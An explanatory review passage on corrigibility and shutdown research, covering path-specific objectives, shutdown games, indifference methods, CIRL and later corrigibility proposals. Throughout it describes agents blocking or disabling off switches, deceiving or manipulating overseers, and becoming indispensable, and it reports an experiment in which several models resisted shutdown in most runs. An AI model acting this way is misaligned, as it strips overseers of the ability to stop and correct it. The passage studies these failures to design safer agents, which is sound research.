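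The change deletes the diagram's arrows from the agent's actions and from the robust state to later delicate variables. The arrows from the robust state must also be deleted because an action could otherwise affect the delicate variables through it. This leaves no directed path from an action to a delicate variable, so the graphical criterion rules out an instrumental control incentive on any of them.

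#### The off switch again

In the off-switch example, let *stopped* be the delicate variable and leaving the switch alone the default action. An ordinary agent values blocking the switch at 9, but here blocking scores only 6, because the designers calculate its score as if the agent still stopped whenever the overseer pressed the switch. Leaving the switch alone still scores 7, so the agent does that.

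The test for an instrumental control incentive gave the same value, 6, and the path-specific objective uses the quantity calculated in that test as the agent's goal. Unlike utility indifference, it doesn't need a compensating reward that makes running and stopping exactly equal in value.

The result holds only if blocking lowers the agent's score. Without that penalty, both actions would score 7, and the objective would give the agent no reason to avoid blocking. Armstrong and Gorman note that such methods often still allow bad policies and remove only part of the incentive to choose them.

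#### Choosing the baseline

Designers have to decide how the delicate variables would have behaved. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to do it.

| Baseline | Assumed behaviour of the delicate variables | What designers need |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | as they would develop under a trusted policy | a good simulation of the whole system |
| State | as some rule predicts from their present values | knowledge of how they usually change |
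| Fixed | as they are now | a record of their present values, and little expected change |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled and the others rules of thumb. Whichever baseline the designers choose, the assumed values must not depend on anything the current action affects, or the incentive comes back.

Several earlier proposals amount to choosing one of these baselines. They include the 2019 designs that cut the link between an agent's action and its later reward function, and decoupled approval, a 2020 method in which a supervisor gives feedback on a different action from the one the agent took. Farquhar and colleagues point out that all of these proposals rely on an unacknowledged assumption that an agent with no motive to disturb the delicate variables will not harm them.

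#### Why experiments cannot measure the score

Beyond a single time step, no experiment can determine a path-specific effect of this kind without further assumptions, because some variables lie on both a kept path and a deleted one. Suppose a post puts the user in a bad mood, which affects both her clicks today and her opinions. To predict her clicks, designers need the mood that the actual post causes. To work out what her opinions would have been under the default post, they need the mood that the default post would have caused. Because she can't be in both moods, a score that depends on both is a cross-world query.

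In a simulator, designers can run both versions with the same random numbers and combine the results. A fixed baseline avoids the contradiction because it requires only a prediction of what a user would click in her actual mood if her opinions stayed as they are. But to check that prediction on a real user, someone would have to keep her opinions from changing.

### Barging and recommending

Farquhar and colleagues ran two experiments, both in simulation. In the smaller one, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route, and the agent can knock them into the river. The person's position is the delicate variable.

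An ordinary agent barges the person off the short path and earns a reward of 10. The path-specific agent uses a fixed baseline and plans as though the person will stay on the path, so it goes the long way and earns 1. This lower reward is intended, because the reward function leaves out the harm to the person. Under a correct reward function, with a penalty of 11 for barging, the ordinary agent's behaviour would score −1 and the path-specific agent's would score 1. The designers could add that penalty here, so the example shows only how the method works.

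The researchers then gave the agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step. Sometimes it barges by accident, and once the person is in the river, it takes the short way. It adapts to the accident without having tried to cause it. It earns 1.43 on average, or 0.9 with the penalty included.

The larger experiment uses a recommender simulation that David Krueger and colleagues published in 2020. It has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Small neural networks predict which articles each user will click and receive a reward of 1 for each click. Users who click become more loyal and visit more often, and all users grow more interested in whatever the system shows them. Every 10 steps, the simulation copies the best-scoring networks over the worst. This selection favours networks that have made their users more predictable, although each network trains only to predict the next click.

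Users' preferences were the delicate variable, while the system was free to win their loyalty. Farquhar and colleagues changed only the score that decides which networks to copy. They tested three versions of this score, one with preferences held at their starting values, one with preferences as they would have developed under random recommendations, and one with preferences following a rule that each user's favourite topic grows slightly more popular at every step. They trained for 2,000 steps and repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds.

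All three baselines slowed the drift in preferences, and the one based on random recommendations worked slightly better than the others. Accuracy did not drop noticeably, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. The paper plots the drift as curves but does not give a single figure for the reduction. Krueger's remedy, which moves the networks to different users at every step, slowed the drift early in training but increased it later because it also made the networks more accurate.

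Preferences drifted under every method, even when the system recommended articles at random, because users in this simulation come to like what they see. An accurate system shows people their favourite topics, which strengthens those tastes even if the system has no incentive to change them. The experiment is good evidence that the method weakens the selection for manipulation when the designers know the system's exact dynamics, as they do in a simulation they can rerun. It also shows that a harmful change can continue after the incentive for it is removed.

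### A cut switch without a motive

Farquhar and colleagues call a variable stable if an agent is unlikely to harm it without trying to influence it. They compare a variable that is both manipulable and stable to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet. A path-specific objective makes an agent safe only if the delicate variables are stable.

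An objective that leaves out the causal route through the off switch may still fail to protect the switch. Suppose the agent finds a faster way of working that earns 1 extra unit of reward however the run ends, but also cuts the power to the switch. The agent still has an incentive to work that way, because the extra reward doesn't depend on the switch.

| Action | Ordinary expected utility | Score with the switch treated as untouched |
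|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 7 | 7 |
| Block the switch | 9 | 6 |
| Work faster, cutting its power | 11 | 8 |

The path-specific agent picks the faster method, as an ordinary agent would, and pressing the switch then does nothing. Under its own objective, the agent gains nothing from the disconnection and would work the same way if the switch stayed connected, but the overseer still cannot use the switch to stop it.

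The agent also has no reason to repair the switch. If its baseline is the switch's present state, it treats a failed switch as given, like the barging agent once the person is in the river. If its baseline is a working switch, its score is already calculated as if pressing the switch stops it, so a repair adds nothing. *Corrigibility* called for an agent that repairs such faults or at least reports them.

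Designers still gain something, because it is easier to protect a switch from accidents than from an agent that is looking for ways around it. Farquhar and colleagues give a similar example from computing. Making a user type "Delete" and the name of a project prevents accidental deletion, though it would not stop an attacker. An engineer could give the switch its own power supply, and an agent with no motive to defeat it might never interfere. But she can't prove that the switch is stable. She can only gather stronger evidence that it is, and one harmful accident would show that it isn't.

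### The world the agent never sees

Armstrong and Gorman had found a different weakness a year earlier, which affects systems that learn from data. Their example is a mobile game that matches each new player with an opponent and profits when players buy items. If a stronger opponent with an expensive weapon beats a newcomer, the newcomer may credit the weapon for the win and buy one. To remove the incentive to arrange such matches, designers could score each match by what the player would have bought if her ranking of the weapons had not changed.

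This works if the only two weapons are a longsword and an equally good sword that is flashier and more expensive. The player learns that swords are useful whichever one the opponent carries, and only her ranking of the two differs. If the system uses her original ranking to predict what she will buy, the prediction is the cheaper sword either way, so the system gains nothing by showing her the flashy one.

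Now suppose the flashy sword is replaced with a mace that is just as good but used differently. A player who loses to a mace also starts learning to use one, so her skills change along with her ranking.

| Skills she is learning | Her ranking of the weapons | What she buys | Does the system ever see this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| sword | equal | longsword | yes |
| mace | mace higher | mace | yes |
| mace | equal | unknown | no |

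The counterfactual score depends on the last row. The system may have learned that purchases follow rankings, in which case it predicts a longsword and the method works. But all its data equally fit the theory that purchases follow skills. If it learned that instead, it predicts a mace and pushes the mace on players as before.

A large and varied dataset might include a few players who belong in the last row, but they would be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who ignores the weapons' power and buys the mace for its looks. The system would then choose everyone's opponents based on what that one artist did.

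The off switch has the same problem if the agent learns its reward from experience. Every run in which it blocked the switch ended with a reward of 9. One formula that fits gives 10 for finishing and 0 for being stopped, and subtracts 1 for blocking. Another gives 9 whenever the agent has blocked the switch, and otherwise 10 for finishing and 0 for being stopped. To score blocking, the agent must imagine a run in which it blocked the switch and was stopped anyway, which has never happened. The first formula gives −1 for that run and the second gives 9, so blocking scores 6 under the first and 9 under the second. An agent that has learned the second formula blocks the switch. Designers can prevent this by supplying the reward formula themselves, which is feasible for a switch but much harder for a person's opinions.

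Commenters proposed including the player's skills in the counterfactual along with her ranking. Holtman thought this would help, but warned that if a designer kept finding more variables to hold fixed, the system would gradually lose its ability to choose opponents sensibly, and picking them at random would then be simpler. Armstrong and Gorman preferred counterfactuals about a random future event that is independent of everything the system can do in the present, since such an event shares no information with its choices.

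Their objection also bears on the charge that the diagrams restate their assumptions. The original diagram had a single arrow from the match to the purchase, which hid the player's skills. Holtman noted that a modeller can replace an arrow with a longer path, or the reverse, without changing the model's predictions, so the number of nodes reflects how much detail the modeller wants. That is true of the predictions, but leaving out the node for skills also hid the variable that could stand in for the ranking, and the graphical criterion gave the same reassuring answer with or without that node.

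### The reply, and impact incentives

A member of the causal incentives group replied that the group agreed with the criticism. An agent with no control incentive on a variable may still influence it as a side effect, especially if the variable and the utility are statistically dependent. To make this clear, the group had renamed "control incentive" to "instrumental control incentive" in *Agent Incentives*, which had just come out.

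Armstrong and Gorman's side answered that the problem is more dangerous than a side effect, because shared information can lead an agent to act as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable. The group member agreed that there might be "some interesting subtleties". The new name prevents a misreading of the theorem, but it doesn't help someone designing the matchmaking system.

Farquhar and colleagues took up part of the objection in 2022. They gave the example of a user for whom the most interesting posts are also the ones that would radicalise her. A system that optimises only for her interest will then radicalise her, whether or not her opinions count towards its score. They called such effects incentivised side effects and left them to future work.

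Carey's 2024 thesis introduced the impact incentive, which covers every variable that has an instrumental control incentive, as well as those an agent would predictably affect as a side effect. Its graphical criterion is also sound and complete, and allows an incentive wherever the older criterion does, and in some other cases. Under the path-specific objective, the agent that works faster has an impact incentive on its switch but no instrumental control incentive.

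Designers can identify the problem by finding an impact incentive, but they still need a way to remove it. The thesis connects the concept to impact measures, which penalise an agent for changing its surroundings. In the example, a penalty of 2 for any change to the switch would reduce the faster method's score from 8 to 6, below the 7 the agent could earn by the slower method, so the agent would leave the switch alone. If the faster method earned 4 extra instead of 1, it would score 11 − 2 = 9, and the agent would use it. Designers would again have to compare the sizes of the penalty and the gain, which a graph cannot do, and an agent may find a way around the penalty's definition.

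The new concept also leaves the mace case unsolved. A diagram with an arrow from the match to the player's ranking correctly shows that the system may change her ranking, but it doesn't let a learning system determine what she would have bought if her ranking had stayed the same.

### Two related designs

Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning* separates the world in which an agent plans from the world in which it acts. Designers write a planning world whose mechanics deliberately differ from the real ones, and the agent finds the best action there and then carries it out in reality. In one of his agents, some arrows into the utility nodes start from a node that represents the past instead of from later versions of that node, which removes the agent's incentive to control those later versions. Carey and colleagues had made the same kind of change for an agent that acts once, and Holtman extended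 it to agents that act repeatedly, including one with an emergency stop button.

He was more careful than the group about what deleting a path achieves. It removes what he called a direct incentive but may leave indirect incentives through other paths, so he preferred to say that the method "suppresses" an incentive. His agents face the difficulties described above, because an action that is harmless in the planning world can cut the power to a real switch.

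Holtman also observed that a recommender scored on original opinions is slightly myopic, because it puts too little effort into actions whose benefits come from changing the user. Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), a training method that Farquhar and other researchers at Google DeepMind proposed in 2025, makes an agent myopic on purpose. The agent learns to maximise only the current step's reward, which includes an overseer's judgement of whether the step looks good for the long run.

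In a causal influence diagram, this method cuts every path from an action through later states to later rewards, whereas a path-specific objective cuts only the paths through the delicate variables. Designers therefore do not have to decide which variables are delicate or estimate what would have happened in circumstances nobody observed. However, the agent pursues a long-term plan only if the overseer can recognise that each step is worthwhile.

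In the two-step version of the off-switch example, blocking the switch lowers reward by 1 at the first step and raises it only at the second, so a myopic agent leaves the switch alone unless the overseer's approval of blocking adds more than 1. The faster method that cuts the power gives an extra 1 immediately, so the agent will still choose it unless the overseer notices its effect on the switch and marks it down.

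## 2023–2024: Shutdown as a joint property of agent and overseer

The earlier methods aim to remove an agent's reason to interfere with its off switch. They treat the overseer as a probability, 0.3 in the off-switch example, and ignore whether she presses the switch at the right time or gains anything when the agent stops. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, added both to the diagram. They defined conditions that the agent and overseer must jointly meet for the switch to protect her, proved that meeting them is enough, and compared four algorithms against the definition. Carey's thesis, which reprints the paper as a chapter, calls these diagrams shutdown games.

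### The shutdown game

In a shutdown game the agent decides twice, and the overseer's request comes between the two decisions:

first decision → request → second decision → shutdown → overseer's utility

The agent first makes a decision that may influence the overseer, alter the switch or build other agents. The overseer then either asks it to stop (*H* = 0) or does not, and the agent makes a second decision, to comply or refuse. *S* is 0 only if the agent and any sub-agents it has made have really shut down. *U* is the overseer's utility, not the agent's, and is 0 for a neutral outcome. A policy is beneficial if E[*U*] is at least 0.

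The 2015 shutdown problem had no variable for what the humans want. The off-switch game had one but assumed a rational or nearly rational human, whereas the overseer in a shutdown game can follow any rule. A shutdown game also separates the decision to comply from the shutdown itself, so it can describe an agent that complies while its copies keep running, or an overseer who shuts down an agent that refuses. Carey and Everitt treat a longer interaction as a series of these games, in which each game's first decision represents everything the agent has done up to then.

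Carey lists the ways a shutdown button can fail to protect its user. The agent may ignore the instruction, influence whether she gives it, or copy itself and so keep affecting the world after it has stopped.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

An agent is obedient if it shuts down whenever the overseer asks:

P(*S* = 0 | do(*H* = 0)) = 1.

Because the formula sets the request from outside, it also covers requests the overseer would never make. Carey and Everitt call an agent "obedient on distribution" if it complies with all the requests she does make.

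The overseer is vigilant if she asks the agent to stop whenever letting it go on would be worse for her than stopping it. Let *o* be what she observes, and let *U*₀ be the utility she would get if someone shut the agent down from outside, by do(*S* = 0). Vigilance then means that

if E[*U* | *o*] < E[*U*₀ | *o*], then *H* = 0.

These averages depend on what the overseer sees and what the agent actually does before and after her request, not on what she believes. An overseer whom the agent has fooled may therefore fail to be vigilant through no fault of her own. A vigilant overseer can also ask for shutdown more often than she needs to, and one who always asks is vigilant.

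An agent is cautious if stopping it, after whatever it has done so far, does not leave the overseer worse off than neutral on average:

E[*U*₀] ≥ 0.

A policy is shutdown instructable if it is obedient, is cautious, and ensures that the overseer is vigilant. It is weakly shutdown instructable if it is obedient only on distribution.

Giving the overseer in the off-switch example a stake in the job shows why all three conditions are included. With probability 0.7 the job is going well, and finishing it is worth 10 to her. With probability 0.3 the job has a fault, and finishing it is worth −50 to her. Stopping is worth 0 in either case. She sees on a screen whether there is a fault, and presses the switch if there is.

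| What the agent does | Condition that fails | Overseer's average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves switch and screen alone, and stops on request | none | 7 |
| Blocks the switch | obedience | −8 |
| Makes the screen always report that all is well | vigilance | −8 |
| Makes itself so necessary that stopping it costs her 60 | caution | −8 |

In the last three rows she gets 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −8, the same as if she had no switch. The agent in the last row is honest and would stop if she asked, but she does not ask because she loses 50 if it continues with a fault and 60 if it stops. An agent that stops on request but leaves a copy running belongs with the one that blocks the switch, because *S* also covers copies.

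#### The guarantee

Carey and Everitt proved that every shutdown instructable policy is beneficial. For each observation the overseer might make, their proof compares her expected utility if the agent continues with her expected utility if it stops.

1. If going on would be worse for her, vigilance ensures that she asks the agent to stop, and obedience ensures that it stops. She gets exactly what shutdown gives her.
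2. If going on would not be worse, she expects at least as much as shutdown would give her.
3. So E[*U* | *o*] ≥ E[*U*₀ | *o*] for every observation, and averaging over observations gives E[*U*] ≥ E[*U*₀].
4. By caution, E[*U*₀] ≥ 0, so E[*U*] ≥ 0.

The guarantee concerns her average utility, so she may still lose in a particular run. It also doesn't require the agent to be useful. An agent that always shuts itself down at once is shutdown instructable as long as stopping is harmless, although the 2015 list ruled out such an agent.

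None of the three conditions needs a cross-world query, unlike the test for an instrumental control incentive. The overseer makes her observations before the agent shuts down, so an experimenter who knew her utility could stop the agent in some runs, let it continue in others, and compare the results between runs with the same observations.

### Shutting down without being asked

A shutdown instructable agent needs an overseer who is always watching, which is often impractical. Carey and Everitt therefore also defined shutdown alignment. A policy is shutdown aligned if the agent shuts down whenever a vigilant overseer would have to ask it to, whether or not anyone asks.

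The running example is a future chatbot trained to keep people talking. Half of its users gain 1 from a conversation and half lose 1, and ending the conversation is worth 0. The chatbot first chooses whether to manipulate the user into asking for the opposite of what she wants, then whether to do what she asks or the reverse.

| Policy | User's average utility | Obedient? | Shutdown aligned? |
|---|---|---|---|
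| Leave her alone and obey | 0.5 | yes | yes |
| Manipulate her and obey | −0.5 | yes | no |
| Manipulate her and do the reverse | 0.5 | no | yes |

The chatbot in the last row reverses the request twice, so each user gets the outcome she wanted. But she has no control over the chatbot, because it works out what is good for her and ignores what she asks.

The first step of the proof above shows that every shutdown instructable policy is shutdown aligned, and the rest shows that a policy that is both shutdown aligned and cautious is beneficial. The chatbot in the last row shows that a shutdown aligned policy need not be shutdown instructable. Carey and Everitt proved that a shutdown aligned policy must be at least weakly shutdown instructable if the agent does not always shut down, its second decision determines whether it shuts down, it is cautious, and it is suitably uncertain about what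 the human wants. Suitable uncertainty means that if the human might have asked it to stop, or might not be vigilant, the agent cannot rule out that stopping is better for her. Such an agent can safely continue only if it has let a vigilant human decide. The off-switch game relied on a similar uncertainty.

#### If the overseer changed her mind

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Alexander Turner suggested that people want corrigible systems because such systems would not obstruct them whatever they came to want, a property he called non-obstruction. Michael Dennis commented that corrigibility might be the only way to achieve non-obstruction. Carey and Everitt turned both ideas into a theorem.

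Carey and Everitt model a change of mind as a pair of interventions, one on the overseer's utility and one on how she decides what to ask for. A policy is non-obstructive for a set of such changes if, after each one, she does at least as well as she would by shutting the agent down. Some changes would make her careless, and no agent could be expected to cope with those, so their theorem covers only changes that preserve her vigilance. It states that a policy is non-obstructive for all such changes if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance.

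One direction follows from the guarantee that an obedient agent with a vigilant overseer does at least as well as shutdown, whatever her utility function is. For the other direction, suppose the agent would disobey in some situation. We can then change the overseer so that she asks it to stop in that situation and disobedience gives her extremely low utility. She is still vigilant, but she would now be better off without the agent. A similar construction covers the case of an agent that lets her vigilance lapse.

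Non-obstruction does not guarantee caution, because it compares the overseer's outcome with shutdown, not with a neutral outcome. The agent that makes itself so necessary that stopping it would leave the overseer with a utility of −60 is non-obstructive, since she gets −8 instead. Shutdown alignment does not imply non-obstruction. If the chatbot's user came to want only that it obey her, the chatbot that does the reverse of what she says would give her −1, while ending the conversation would give her 0.

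Carey and Everitt use this theorem to justify a strict definition, because any lapse in vigilance or obedience makes the human worse off with the agent than without it in some possible world. That conclusion depends on a very large set of possible changes. The proof gives the overseer new values that penalize exactly the situation in which the agent fails, however rare, and the real overseer may not care much about that situation.

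### Four algorithms against the definition

In the off-switch example, utility indifference gives the agent 10 for stopping, the same as for finishing. The scores below include the faster way of working, which earns 1 extra and cuts the power to the switch. They also include causal indifference, a variant Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016.

| Action | Ordinary agent | Utility indifference | Causal indifference |
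|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Block the switch | 9 | 9 | −11 |
| Work faster, cutting its power | 11 | 11 | −9 |

Under utility indifference, the agent has no reason to resist the overseer, because it gets 10 whether or not she stops it, and blocking the switch would reduce that by 1. It has no reason to keep the switch working either, so it chooses the faster method and gets 11. In effect, it plans as though nobody will ever ask it to stop. This also explains why, as Soares and colleagues found, it won't give up any utility to make the machines it builds stoppable.

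Causal indifference makes the agent prepare for a shutdown request without trying to influence whether it comes. Designers add two scores, one for the normal task under do(*H* = 1), where nobody asks the agent to stop, and one for shutting down under do(*H* = 0), where somebody does. In the table, the shutdown score is 0 if the agent stops and −20 if it doesn't. Leaving the switch alone scores 10 + 0, blocking it scores 9 − 20, and the faster method scores 11 − 20. Any penalty greater than 1 would deter the agent from using the faster method. An agent that found the switch already broken would give up 1 point to repair it, since 9 + 0 is better than 10 − 20. The objective is path-specific because it removes the path from the agent's first decision to the request but keeps the path from the request to the shutdown.

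Neither method gives the agent a reason to keep the overseer informed. Suppose only the agent can see the fault, and reporting it lowers the agent's payoff by 1. Both methods treat the request as fixed, so they score reporting at 9 and silence at 10. The agent stays silent, the overseer has no reason to press on that particular occasion, and her average payoff is −8.

#### What each algorithm assumes

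Carey and Everitt proved that each method works under certain conditions, and the conditions show what the method leaves out. Utility indifference returns a weakly shutdown instructable policy if four things hold:

- every plan that is best when nobody asks the agent to stop also keeps the overseer vigilant
- after any such plan, the agent is still able to obey the requests she makes
- whatever the agent does, there is some chance of a request and some chance of none
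- every policy is cautious

The faster method breaks the second condition, since nothing the agent does later can restore the power in time. Causal indifference gives full shutdown instructability as long as some obedient policy exists and the best policy under causal indifference ensures vigilance and is cautious. Both results rely on what Carey and Everitt call a bridging assumption, that an agent with no interest in the request will leave the overseer vigilant.

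They also built a case in which the assumption fails. An operator wants shutdown half the time, and the agent gets a small bonus if it manipulates her. Once manipulated, she sometimes fails to ask for shutdown when she wants it. Under both indifference methods, the agent manipulates her and then obeys whatever she says, because neither method accounts for the effect of manipulation on her request. Her average utility is −0.25, so she would have been better off with no agent.

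Carey and Everitt showed that a CIRL agent, which serves the human's own utility, is shutdown aligned if four conditions hold: the agent knows the human's values by its second decision, it controls its own shutdown, it knows what the human has observed, and the human never asks for shutdown unnecessarily.

In their counterexample, an operator wants one of three options and names the one she wants. The agent can tamper with her so that she names the next option on the list, then correct for the shift. In an alternative version, tampering doesn't change what she names. Tampering yields slightly more utility than leaving her alone if the agent guesses the right version, so a CIRL agent always tampers and interprets her answer according to the version it thinks more likely. If it guesses wrong, her expected utility is −2/3. An agent that left her alone and did what she said would give her 2/3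 in either version.

The fourth algorithm, constrained optimisation, is Carey and Everitt's own. The agent maximises its reward, but only among policies that are obedient and cautious and ensure vigilance. If any such policy exists, the algorithm finds one, and it is shutdown instructable because these three constraints define shutdown instructability.

| Algorithm | Obedience | Vigilance | Caution |
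|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | only to requests that occur, and only if the agent can still stop | assumed | assumed of every policy |
| Causal indifference | yes, if any policy is obedient | assumed | assumed |
| CIRL | only if its beliefs about the human are right | may manipulate her | not guaranteed |
| Constrained optimisation | imposed | imposed | imposed |

These results are not an impossibility proof. Carey and Everitt show that their conditions are sufficient, but not that they are necessary. The counterexamples show that particular algorithms fail in particular models, so a better algorithm remains possible. The closest thing to a negative result is the theorem on non-obstruction, which shows that a policy must be obedient and ensure vigilance to be safe against every vigilance-preserving change of mind. This constrains what an algorithm has to achieve, but does not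 show that any algorithm must fail. A true impossibility result came later, for the five demands from 2015. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, argues that no agent maximising a single stream of reward can meet all five in every environment where the reward function scores some harmful states as good and an action can permanently rewrite the agent's reward.

### Behaviour and motive

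*Corrigibility* asked for an agent that does not attempt to manipulate or deceive its programmers, which is partly a demand about its motives. Carey and Everitt's conditions concern only the agent's actions and their consequences. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, keeps wording like that of *Corrigibility* and asks for agents that "do not try to prevent shutdown requests".

The two approaches disagree about some agents. The agent that works faster and cuts the power to its switch fails Carey and Everitt's obedience condition, but a definition based on motive misses it because it is not trying to prevent shutdown. An agent that argues unsuccessfully against every shutdown request but always stops when told can meet all three of their conditions. A definition based on motive catches this agent, and its overseer would have good reason to worry about it.

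Carey and Everitt based their definition on behaviour because it is easier to test than motive. A tester doesn't need access to the agent's internals or have to assume that the agent maximises anything, which matters for language models. A definition based on motive would first need a formal account of intention.

Later tests come close to measuring obedience. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told each model partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, all from 2025, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3, 0% for GPT-5 and 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still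 resisted 2% of the time when told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction. Thorstad adds that researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining to them how to shut themselves down.

A model that resists 2% of the time is not obedient under Carey and Everitt's definition, which requires compliance with probability 1. A test can show that a model fails this condition, but no number of successful runs can show that it passes, particularly when the results depend so heavily on the wording of the request. The experiment also leaves out vigilance and caution, because no human had anything at stake.

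#### What the definition lets through

Carey and Everitt acknowledge that a shutdown instructable agent may still manipulate people. It can influence the overseer's mood, her preferences, or her instructions about matters other than shutdown, as long as it does enough good that she still benefits from letting it continue. Their example is an agent that cures cancer and manipulates a human into giving it more computing power. An agent might even manipulate the overseer into being vigilant.

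They argue that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance cannot use threats or deception, or withhold information, to avoid shutdown. The off-switch example shows that the definition does allow some deception. Suppose the overseer loses 20 instead of 50 when a faulty job is finished, and the agent makes her screen always report that all is well. Given what she can see, letting it run is now worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 to her on average, which is better than stopping it. She is therefore vigilant even if she never presses the switch, and the agent is shutdown instructable. With an honest screen, she would have stopped the faulty jobs and got 7 on average. The definition permits the agent to hide every fault and avoid every shutdown because she still gains on average.

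### Who keeps the overseer vigilant

The definition makes the agent responsible for ensuring vigilance, but the theory does not explain how an agent could come to do so. The results on indifference assume vigilance, while constrained optimisation imposes it, but the algorithm must know the human's true utility function to check that constraint or the one on caution. Carey and Everitt point out that designers who had this function could build an agent to maximise it and would have little need for a switch. They also accept that an algorithm that takes the function as an input is not a satisfactory solution, because a corrigible agent was supposed to be safe when its designers had got that function wrong.

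They list some existing methods that may come close without the exact function. AI advisers could debate the merits of a plan in front of the overseer, an agent could learn to describe the consequences of its plans, and interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, could help detect lies. To encourage caution, designers could use impact penalties that favour small or reversible effects. They expect some of these methods to fall short of ensuring vigilance with probability 1.

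Obedience does not depend on the human's values, but designers still have to define shutdown. Switching off a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and switching off one that has delegated its work to other agents might achieve nothing. Carey and Everitt suggest that the system should ideally stop influencing the world and responsibly hand control back to the user.

Vigilance also depends on how much the overseer can see. In the original example, where a fault costs 50, an overseer with no screen expects −8 from letting the agent run. To be vigilant she must press every time, which protects her but makes the agent useless. With a screen, she presses only when there is a fault and expects 7. If she overlooks a fault with probability *q*, she expects 7 − 15*q*, which is positive until she misses nearly half of the faults. The theorem does not cover an overseer who is vigilant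 only most of the time.

The overseer's attention is also limited. *The Oversight Game* (2025) studies when a human with limited capacity should step in. The definition of vigilance leaves this question out because it requires her to act every time it matters. Giving the overseer more information could improve her vigilance but weaken obedience in some agents. Nayebi cites a finding by Garber and colleagues that, in a version of the off-switch game where each side sees only part of the situation, telling the human more can make the robot less inclined to wait for her decision.

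#### Restating the premises or locating the difficulty

The objection that the theory only restates its assumptions has some force here. The theory assumes that the overseer asks for shutdown whenever she should, that the agent then stops, and that stopping does her no harm. Together, these come very close to assuming that she will not be harmed. The proof takes a few lines, and nobody knows how to ensure that the premise it relies on most holds.

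The definition does, however, add caution, which is missing from the 2015 list. Without that condition, it is easy to overlook an agent that protects itself by becoming indispensable. Carey and Everitt's theorem on non-obstruction shows that obedience and vigilance are necessary for a strong kind of control as well as sufficient for a weak one. Comparing the algorithms also shows that causal indifference fixes the failure to prepare for shutdown but leaves the overseer as uninformed as before. The remaining problem for indifference methods is to give the agent a reason to tell the overseer what she needs to know.

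Carey reached much the same view in 2024. He wrote that the field still needs a theory of how to assure vigilance, and in particular how to give an AI system an incentive to provide its overseer with all the information she needs. Obedience, vigilance and caution depend on exactly how one variable responds to another, which a graph does not show, and the chapter makes little use of the graphical criteria. He also recommended that researchers start from safety problems such as control and use incentive concepts where they help, instead of developing the concepts first and then looking for applications.

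### Later work on the three conditions

When Carey finished his thesis, he thought it was too early to judge the paper's influence, but he hoped the definition would become a standard for comparing proposals. Two later papers on corrigible agents use the definition in roughly that way, but neither supplies the missing account of vigilance.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) proposes a way to turn almost any goal into one that accepts correction. The agent first gets the option of refusing any correction without penalty, so it has no reason to give up anything to block one. Designers then score each action as if the agent had refused, and add a small bonus for accepting. With a bonus of 0.1, leaving the off switch alone scores 10.1 and blocking it scores 9.1, so the agent leaves it alone and accepts the request to stop. But the faster method that cuts the power scores 11.1, so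 the agent prefers it, as it does under utility indifference. Hudson notes that the transformation does not strictly discourage actions that prevent corrections without lowering the agent's score, and that developers should therefore ensure that disrupting the correction channel lowers the score at least slightly.

Hudson claims to meet only the obedience condition and suggests that the original goal can lead to vigilance and caution. This would work if the original goal gave enough weight to keeping the human informed and to being safe to stop. But people want to be able to correct an agent because its original goal may be wrong.

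Nayebi uses the guarantee more directly. He objects that research with causal influence diagrams assumes access to the human's utility, which limits its use in practice. His own agent has five scores, for deferring to the human, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, having little impact and doing its task, weighted so that no gain on a lower-ranked score can make up for a loss on a higher-ranked one. He proves that in a one-round off-switch game this agent always waits for the human's decision, which makes it obedient. Assuming vigilance and caution as well, he applies Carey and Everitt's theorem to conclude that the human benefits on average.

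He also proves that corrigibility, in the 2015 sense, and benefit to the human are logically independent. An agent can respond to every correction and still do harm if the human corrects it badly, or it can ignore her and do good. Vigilance and caution connect the two in his result, as they do in Carey and Everitt's.

Nayebi's version of caution is narrower than Carey and Everitt's. It requires only that shutting down at the start does the human no harm on average, whereas theirs also covers anything the agent has since done to make stopping harmful. The difference matters only in games with several rounds, because in a one-round game the agent has had no time to do anything. Over several rounds, Nayebi relies on the separate score for low impact to restrain the agent.

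Nayebi also considers an agent that has learned its five scores with a small error. The probability that it acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible is at most proportional to that error, and so is the human's expected loss. But the proof still assumes that the human asks for shutdown every time she should.

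## 2022–2026: From drawn diagrams to trained systems

All of these results start from a diagram drawn by a researcher and assume an agent that pursues the diagram's objective as well as it can. A trained system comes without a diagram, and its developers may not know what objective it has learned. From 2022, the causal incentives group looked for experiments that would supply this missing information. Little of the work concerns shutdown directly, but the off-switch example shows how useful each result would be to someone checking a real switch.

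### Finding the decisions by experiment

*Discovering Agents*, by Zachary Kenton and five co-authors, defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm is an agent because it would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

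The paper's main example is a mouse that stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If an experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, and the mouse has time to learn this, it will go left instead.

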